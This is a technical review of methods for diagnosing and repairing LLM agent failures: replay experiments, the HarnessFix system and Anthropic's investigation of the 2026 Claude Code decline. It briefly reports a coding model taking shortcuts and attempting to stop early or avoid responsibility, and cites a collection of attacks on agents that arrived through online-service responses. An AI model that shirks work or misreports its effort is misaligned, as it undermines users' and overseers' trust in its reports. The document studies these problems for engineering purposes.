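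Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied the same idea to real coding tasks. They restarted an agent from many points in 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified and measured its chance of success from each point. The decisive step is the one where that chance drops most. They then gave the runs to four OpenAI models and collected 188 answers about where the first mistake was.

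| Where the answer fell | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 |
| At the largest drop | 7 |
| After the drop, while the agent could still succeed | 45 |
| After the chance of success had become very small | 43 |
| "No mistake" | 26 |

For 66 percent of the labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the labeled step. Restarting the agent at the point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success rate from 44 to 57 percent, while restarting at the step a model had labeled lowered it slightly.

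Some of the labels may still be right despite these results. If a model makes the same bad decision every time it reaches a certain point, its chance of success is already zero before the decision, so the decision can't lower it. Suppose the refund agent always pays after a time-out. Asking it to decide again at step 3 would change nothing, and the largest drop would be at step 1. A reader who blames step 3 is comparing the agent with a better one, whereas Shen and colleagues compare it with its own usual behaviour. Their comparison suits a program that has to decide when to restart. They used only tasks that the agent passed in two to six of eight attempts.

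When an agent repeats a mistake on retrying, correcting it requires a different action. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collects 62 such failures from a simulated shop's back office, where agents refund customers, cancel orders and adjust stock. A model reads the failed run and names one step and a replacement action. The program restores the simulation to just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. As a *placebo*, it does the same with the agent's original action. The *causal repair* score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the placebo.

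If the refund agent succeeded in all five runs with a new action and in two of five with its original action, the score would be 60 points instead of 100. This correction matters even for repeated failures, because the agent succeeded 27.7 percent of the time when the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action there.

The 13 models' scores ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete e-mail about compensation. Nine models rewrote the e-mail at step 43, which raised the number of successes from one in five attempts to four or five. Three models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which also helped. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed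 the amount of a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times with the placebo.

Scoring the models by how often they agreed with each other would have ranked them differently. GPT-6 Astra most often chose the step that the other models preferred, but came eighth in causal repair. Canale and Soulis also cite a study in which always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on existing benchmarks with labels. That shortcut did not help in the replay, where GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points when they forced it to choose the last step.

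A good diagnosis after the fact also doesn't guarantee good supervision. When GPT-6.1 Sol watched the same 62 runs as they unfolded and could replace one action before it took effect, its repairs gained only 30.6 points. It often intervened early by making the agent read something, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward.

### Whether every causal claim needs a replay

In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed a reporting standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. They say anyone making such a claim should restore the agent and its environment to an earlier state, change only that part of the history, and run the agent forward, or else use a less demanding method already validated against such experiments. They argue that a completed transcript can show what accompanied a failure but not what would have happened if the history had been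 different.

In one of their own analyses, which covered a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9 percent of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. That figure is weak evidence that such responses are especially dangerous. It mostly reflects how the people who built the collection chose the tasks, since they had put 84.6 percent of the tasks they could classify into that category.

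A restored run can behave differently from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved files left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and all the copies matched the original after the researchers added it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want every replay study to report how often an unchanged, restored run matches the original. The mismatch never changed a final grade in their test, which used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it is unclear how often such errors would lead to a wrong diagnosis.

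The first objection to replaying failed runs is the cost. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run. At 10 cents each, that would come to about 33 dollars, which is hard to justify for one mistaken refund. ReplayRCA needs only ten continuations to test a diagnosis, because it tests one step that a model has already chosen. A builder can likewise use a label to decide where to replay, as long as they treat the label as a guess until the replay has tested it.

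Some runs can't be restored. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 74 percent of the runs they tried, even though these took place in closed software environments. In a real shop, the payment has left the account, the e-mail has arrived, and the customer remembers the conversation. The builder can recreate the records in a test system and have a model play the customer, but the result depends partly on how realistic the simulated customer is. If the builder edits only the conversation history, it can contradict the payment records, for example by leaving out a refund that they still show.

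In the kettle example, a single-decision replay like ContextEvo's is enough, because the failure is the decision itself. The builder sends the model the input from step 3, with and without the time-out, and records whether it requests the payment. Doing this doesn't require restoring the shop's earlier state.

Builders can check the code around the model without a replay, because one test call to `process_refund` shows whether it pays an unverified customer. The replay standard makes sense for published explanations of why agents fail, because other people will build on those explanations. Applying it to every fault in a shop's log would use money the builder could spend on repairs.

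### From failed runs to repaired files

So far, these methods have mainly located the step responsible for a failure. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessFix, which also looks for the file that needs changing. To learn how developers repair agents, the researchers first collected about 57,780 issues, code changes and release notes from 30 open-source projects, sorted them with a model, and had people check its work. About 45 percent concerned the harness, though many of these records may describe ordinary development rather than faults.

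The study uses the seven parts of a harness from the survey by Li, Xiao and colleagues, and found flaws in all seven. Three kinds were the most common, and 29 of the 30 projects had them:

- **Control flow:** the agent repeats useless actions, loses track of the task or finishes too early.
- **Tools:** a tool's arguments are ambiguous, or its error messages don't help the model recover.
- **Logs:** the records lack the details needed to explain a failure.

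Control-flow flaws were more common in agents built for long tasks, and verification flaws in harnesses built for benchmarks.

HarnessFix uses four LLM agents, which build a map of the run, diagnose the failure, write a repair and test it. The map contains every step with its input, output and effect on the outside world. *Data links* show where the information in each input came from, and *control links* show why the harness moved from one step to the next. Each link points to the lines of code, prompt or configuration responsible for it.

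The paper's main example comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. The agent had to request a payment from another user. The documentation it had read required the user's e-mail address in the request, but the model left it out. When the request failed, the harness caught the error without reporting it and marked the step as a success. A final check relied on that status and allowed the agent to finish, although no payment request existed.

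HarnessFix starts from the failed test and follows the links backwards. It traces the failure to the final check, which accepted a step with no effect, and to the logging, which hid the error. The repair shows the error to the model and lets the agent finish only if a payment request exists. The model caused the first error by omitting the address, but HarnessFix can't change the model, so it looks for a place where the harness could have caught the omission. Its diagnosis is useful but depends on which changes the designers allowed.

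Before editing anything, HarnessFix groups similar diagnoses from different runs, since a single failure may be an accident. It then chooses from a list of standard repairs taken from the 30 projects and specifies which files the repair may change. It accepts the repair only if the target fault becomes rarer on a separate set of tasks and the agent doesn't start failing too many tasks it could already do.

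With GPT-5 mini, this raised success rates on unseen tasks by 6.3 to 18.4 percentage points across four benchmarks. Four other models also improved on every benchmark, by at least 5.9 points. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results, including versions of HarnessFix with one part removed or weakened.

| Version | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 43.3% | 45.3% | 36.7% | 17.6% |
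| Changes to prompts only | 50.6% | 48.3% | 37.4% | 18.6% |
| No diagnosis, only summaries of the runs | 51.1% | 50.7% | 38.1% | 21.6% |
| Free editing instead of standard repairs | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.4% | 18.6% |
| No test for side effects before accepting a repair | 55.6% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 24.5% |
| Complete HarnessFix | 61.7% | 57.3% | 43.0% | 26.5% |

The complete version gained 11.4 points on average, compared with 3.0 for prompt changes alone and 4.7 without the diagnosis. Prompt changes alone did best on GAIA's research questions, where they produced two fifths of the full gain, and did almost nothing on AppWorld and Terminal-Bench. This is some of the clearest evidence that many failures need a repair outside the prompt, but the other repairs covered context, tools and control flow together, so their separate effects are unknown. The Terminal-Bench result is the weakest because the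 full gain there was only about three tasks out of 34.

HarnessFix also beat Meta-Harness by 2.6 to 5.0 points, although Meta-Harness used 64 to 101 percent more tokens.

Three people labelled 80 failed runs to test the diagnoses. With only the raw trajectory, HarnessFix named the same step as they did in 55.0 percent of cases and scored 58.4 percent for identifying the responsible part of the harness. With the full map, the figures rose to 85.0 and 86.2 percent. The map clearly helps a model reach the same conclusion as a careful reader. But the diagnoses were again checked against labels rather than by replaying the runs, and other readers might have chosen different labels.

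### Whether a successful repair proves the diagnosis

A limit inside `process_refund` would prevent the 140-dollar payment whether the model had misread the rule, lost the result of the identity check or received a misleading summary, so preventing the payment would not show which of these had happened. Similarly, in CausalFlow's experiments on programming tasks, a simpler method that has the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3 percent of the failures without identifying a responsible step, while CausalFlow repaired 41.2 percent.

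A repair can also work for one model and fail for another. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) tested corrections to single steps in failed runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks. When they chose the correction by trying each option with the larger Qwen2.5-14B instead of the small model itself, the small model's chance of success was 25 percentage points lower. Twenty trials with the larger model were no more useful for choosing a correction than two with the small one. In one run, the best correction for both models was going to the fridge, but at step 0 for the small model and at step 20 for the larger one.

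The same was true of a model and its successor. After one round of training on successful repairs, the new version chose corrections that left the old version 55 to 60 points worse off than the corrections the old version chose for itself. A diagnosis should therefore include the exact model version that will run the repair, and a builder who changes models can't assume that old diagnoses still hold.

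HarnessFix's repairs transferred better, perhaps because they changed code that every model relies on. The harness repaired for GPT-5 mini on GAIA also improved all four other models tested in it, by 5.5 to 9.5 points. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only 5.5 points, compared with 17.7 from a harness repaired for that model.

HarnessFix did worse without its diagnoses, which suggests that they contain useful information. But removing them also removed detailed evidence about the runs, so the drop doesn't show that the diagnoses identify the true causes. A stricter test would give the repair agent the same evidence with a deliberately wrong diagnosis. If the repairs worked just as well, the benefit would come from the evidence rather than from a correct diagnosis.

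A builder can test a diagnosis more directly by checking a prediction that doesn't follow from the other explanations. If the refund agent paid because a summary contained the false statement "identity confirmed", correcting those two words should stop it from requesting the payment, while changing two unrelated words should not. If the agent still requests the payment with a correct summary, the summary wasn't the only cause.

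The shop should add the limit without waiting for this experiment. But the builder still needs to know why the model asked for the payment. If the cause was a false "identity confirmed", the agent may also let a stranger change a customer's delivery address or hear their past orders, and a refund limit won't prevent that.

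## Tracing a decline in a product: Claude Code in March and April 2026

One bad refund can be investigated by examining its trajectory, but when thousands of users say that an agent has got worse, no single run can show whether anything has changed. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code forgot what it was doing, took shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The models' weights had not changed, and neither had the API, through which other programs call the models directly.

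| Change | Layer | Active | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Harness (a setting) | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | Context | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
| Line limiting the length of answers | Prompt | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

### The three changes

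**Reasoning effort** is a setting that affects how long the model thinks before it answers or acts. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made it the default on 4 March and told users in a dialog. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company went back to high effort. The rule for classifying changes fits this case poorly, because the setting changes neither the model's input nor what a tool does. It belongs to the harness in the wide sense, since Claude Code sends the value with every call.

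**The deleted reasoning** was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the message list, so that later calls include the model's reasons for its edits. After an idle hour, the cached copy of the conversation has expired and the next call has to process everything again. Anthropic wanted to make that one call cheaper by leaving out old reasoning. Instead, after an idle hour, Claude Code made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning at every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was using tools, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The model continued with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The changed input also missed the cache each time, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

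**The length limit** was meant to make Claude Opus 4.7 less verbose. In a new line of the system prompt, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline, and Anthropic released the line together with the model on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Anthropic says the line lowered quality in combination with other prompt changes, so it might have been harmless in a different prompt.

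### Why it looked like one vague decline

The complaints had no common starting date or symptom because the three changes affected users differently and at different times. Someone who worked in short sessions in March was affected only by the lower effort. Someone who returned to a session after lunch at the end of March was also affected by the bug, or only by the bug if they had set the effort to high themselves. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes was active, at least for users who had installed the repaired version.

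Users tried to find the cause themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes them swapping anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts on several forums. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) linked the complaints to the lower default effort. This was correct but incomplete, and a partial explanation can easily end a search too soon. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that others suspected Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. The company denies ever degrading its models on purpose.

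Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of its coding tasks, against 51 percent for Opus 4.1 and 50 percent for Sonnet 4.5. These figures compare models with one another, so they can't show whether Claude Code got worse between February and April.

### Why tests, reviews and staff missed it

Many of Anthropic's staff used a different build of Claude Code, meant for testing new features. An internal-only experiment with message queues made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. So did an unrelated change in how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build.

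The bug also required an unusual state, a session left idle for an hour. An automated test that starts a fresh session and finishes within minutes never reaches that state. For some users, however, idle sessions were normal. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when the report came out and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

Reviewers had a different difficulty. The bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's context management, the API and the reasoning feature, and several human and automated reviews missed it. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one known bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms such a reviewer raises on harmless changes.

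The length limit passed the original evaluations because they were too narrow. A regression suite can catch losses only in the abilities its tasks test, and it can miss small losses even in those.

### How many trials it takes to see a small drop

Anthropic doesn't say what the 3 percent refers to, how many tasks the evaluation had or how uncertain the result was. Suppose it means 3 percentage points of a success rate, from 80 to 77 percent. This is an assumption. To tell two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart, a builder needs about this many independent trials of each version:

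*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop, known as the test's power. For a drop from 80 to 77 percent, the result is 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,900 trials per version. If Anthropic meant a relative drop of 3 percent, from 80 to 77.6 percent, the result is about 4,500 trials per version.

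The refund agent's suite has 50 tasks with 10 trials each. If those 500 trials per version are independent, its builder would detect a 3-point drop only about one time in five, and would reliably detect only drops of about 7.5 points or more.

Running both versions on the same tasks reduces how many are needed, because the builder can then ignore the tasks on which both succeed or both fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends McNemar's test, which does this. If *d* is the share of tasks on which the results differ, the builder needs about 7.85 × (*d* − 0.03²) / 0.03² tasks.

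| Tasks with different results | Tasks needed, each run once per version |
|---|---|
| 10% (6.5% passed only by the old version, 3.5% only by the new) | 860 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 34% (every task equally hard, results independent) | 2,940 |

Pairing saves the most when some tasks are reliably easy and others reliably hard. In the last row it saves nothing, because all the disagreement comes from chance.

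A builder who wants to know how an agent performs on tasks in general learns more from adding new tasks than from repeating the same ones. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), collecting ten answers instead of one to each of 198 questions lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Using ten times as many questions, with one answer each, would lower it to about 4.2 points.

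A 3-point drop in a single run is weak evidence of a real decline. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Searching through many evaluations also raises the risk of a false positive. If a harmless line is tested on 20 independent evaluations at the 5 percent significance level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one shows a significant difference. In Anthropic's case, two models scored lower on the same evaluation, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing the line was also easy, so the company didn't need to be certain.

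### What one user's logs could show

The most detailed evidence from outside the company came from one heavy user's logs. A developer posting as benvanik (2026) had Claude analyse 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April for *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* names Stella Laurenzo as the person who published the audit on GitHub.

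| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files the model had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

These numbers come from recorded tool calls, so they are better evidence than impressions. They show that in this user's sessions, the model increasingly edited code without looking at it first.

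The cause is much less clear. The number of reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the week after, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, pointed to an earlier change. When Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February, Claude Code switched to a mode in which the model controls how long it thinks. The timing fits, but the model changed at the same time, and the logs can't separate the effects of the two changes. The logs also cover only a week of the reasoning bug and end before the length limit took effect.

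The audit attributed the decline to Claude Code's hiding of the model's reasoning, which began in early March. According to bcherny, this changed only the display, and the model went on reasoning as before. Text missing from a stored log therefore doesn't prove that the model thought less. The audit also estimated the length of each block of reasoning from a signature attached to it. By late February this estimate had fallen by about two thirds, again before the first of Anthropic's three changes.

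The user's work changed too. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time, and in March five to ten or more across ten projects. Some of the new tasks may have needed less reading. The audit's count of the model's attempts to stop early or avoid responsibility is also weaker evidence than it looks. A script caught 173 attempts after 8 March and none before, but the user had written the script in response to this behaviour, so the earlier count may be zero only because the script was not yet running.

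As InfoQ writes, the symptoms in the audit closely match the three causes Anthropic gave, but the dates match poorly. The audit gave Anthropic good reason to investigate, though it did not show which change to reverse.

### The faults of September 2025

Even when the weights are unchanged, the fault may lie outside the harness. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers an earlier decline, in August and September 2025, caused by faults in the servers that run the model.

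- **Routing:** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer contexts. At first this affected 0.8 percent of its requests, but a routine change in how the company spread the load raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a far worse time than others.
- **Corrupted output:** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. A few users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
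- **Dropped tokens:** A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. It came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. An older workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed it, believing they had repaired the underlying problem.

Users again described a decline that seemed random, and the company's evaluations again missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. But in this case the API was faulty too, so an engineer who compared Claude Code with direct calls to the model could have found both equally bad and wrongly concluded that nothing had changed.

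### A procedure for the next decline

The two incidents suggest an order in which to search. Each step rules out some of the possible locations.

| Step | Fault from spring 2026 that it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Fix the model version and record every setting sent with it | The lower effort, because the records from before and after 4 March differ in that value |
| Run the same tasks in the product and through the bare API | The lower effort and the length limit, given enough trials |
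| Replay stored sessions, including some that sat idle | The deleted reasoning |
| Remove lines from the system prompt one at a time | The length limit |
| Release each change to a small, random group first | Potentially all three, if the builder measures the quality of the results |

Before any of this, the builder should compare two batches of runs from the same version, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for models. If those batches differ by 3 points, a 3-point gap between versions is not evidence of a fault.

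The bare API can't edit files, so the comparison needs a small harness that never changes. The product will normally score differently from the API with this harness, so a change in the gap suggests that the cause is in the product, while a drop in both scores suggests that it is in the model or its servers. To find the faults of September 2025, Anthropic would have had to compare the API's results with earlier ones and compare results from different types of server.

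Unlike in the replay of a single failed run, the builder here feeds a stored session through both the old and new builds and compares the requests they send, before any model answers. This needs no statistics, because the instruction to discard reasoning either appears at every turn or it doesn't. The builder can simulate the idle hour with an artificial clock, but has to use the public build with the public settings and record the instructions to the API as well as the messages. The deletion took place after the request had left Claude Code, so a log of the messages alone could have looked complete.

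Testing the removal of each prompt line takes more runs than any other step. If a prompt has 40 lines and each test takes 860 paired tasks, the shortened prompts alone need 34,400 runs. A builder can reduce that number by removing several lines together and splitting up only the groups whose removal changes the results, but this may miss lines whose opposite effects cancel out.

OpenAI ran a similar search in October 2025, after complaints about Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the company moved all its staff to the public setup, removed more than 60 switches for optional features, and tested recent client versions, prompt changes and types of hardware. The prompt changes were harmless. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and results got worse as the number of compactions in a session increased. The team found no single large fault, so a careful search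 may end with several small repairs.

Anthropic has since promised gradual releases, broader evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and more staff using the public build. A gradual release allows a fairer comparison than the log audit, because users with and without the change work during the same weeks and otherwise differ only by chance. A popular product also collects thousands of sessions quickly. But Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first in 2025, and it still missed the server faults because its measurements were not sensitive enough.

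The lower effort would have been the hardest to judge this way. Anthropic already knew that it made results slightly worse, and most users kept the new default, which the company could easily have mistaken for approval. To learn whether the shorter waits were worth it, Anthropic would have had to ask users in both groups how well their work had gone.
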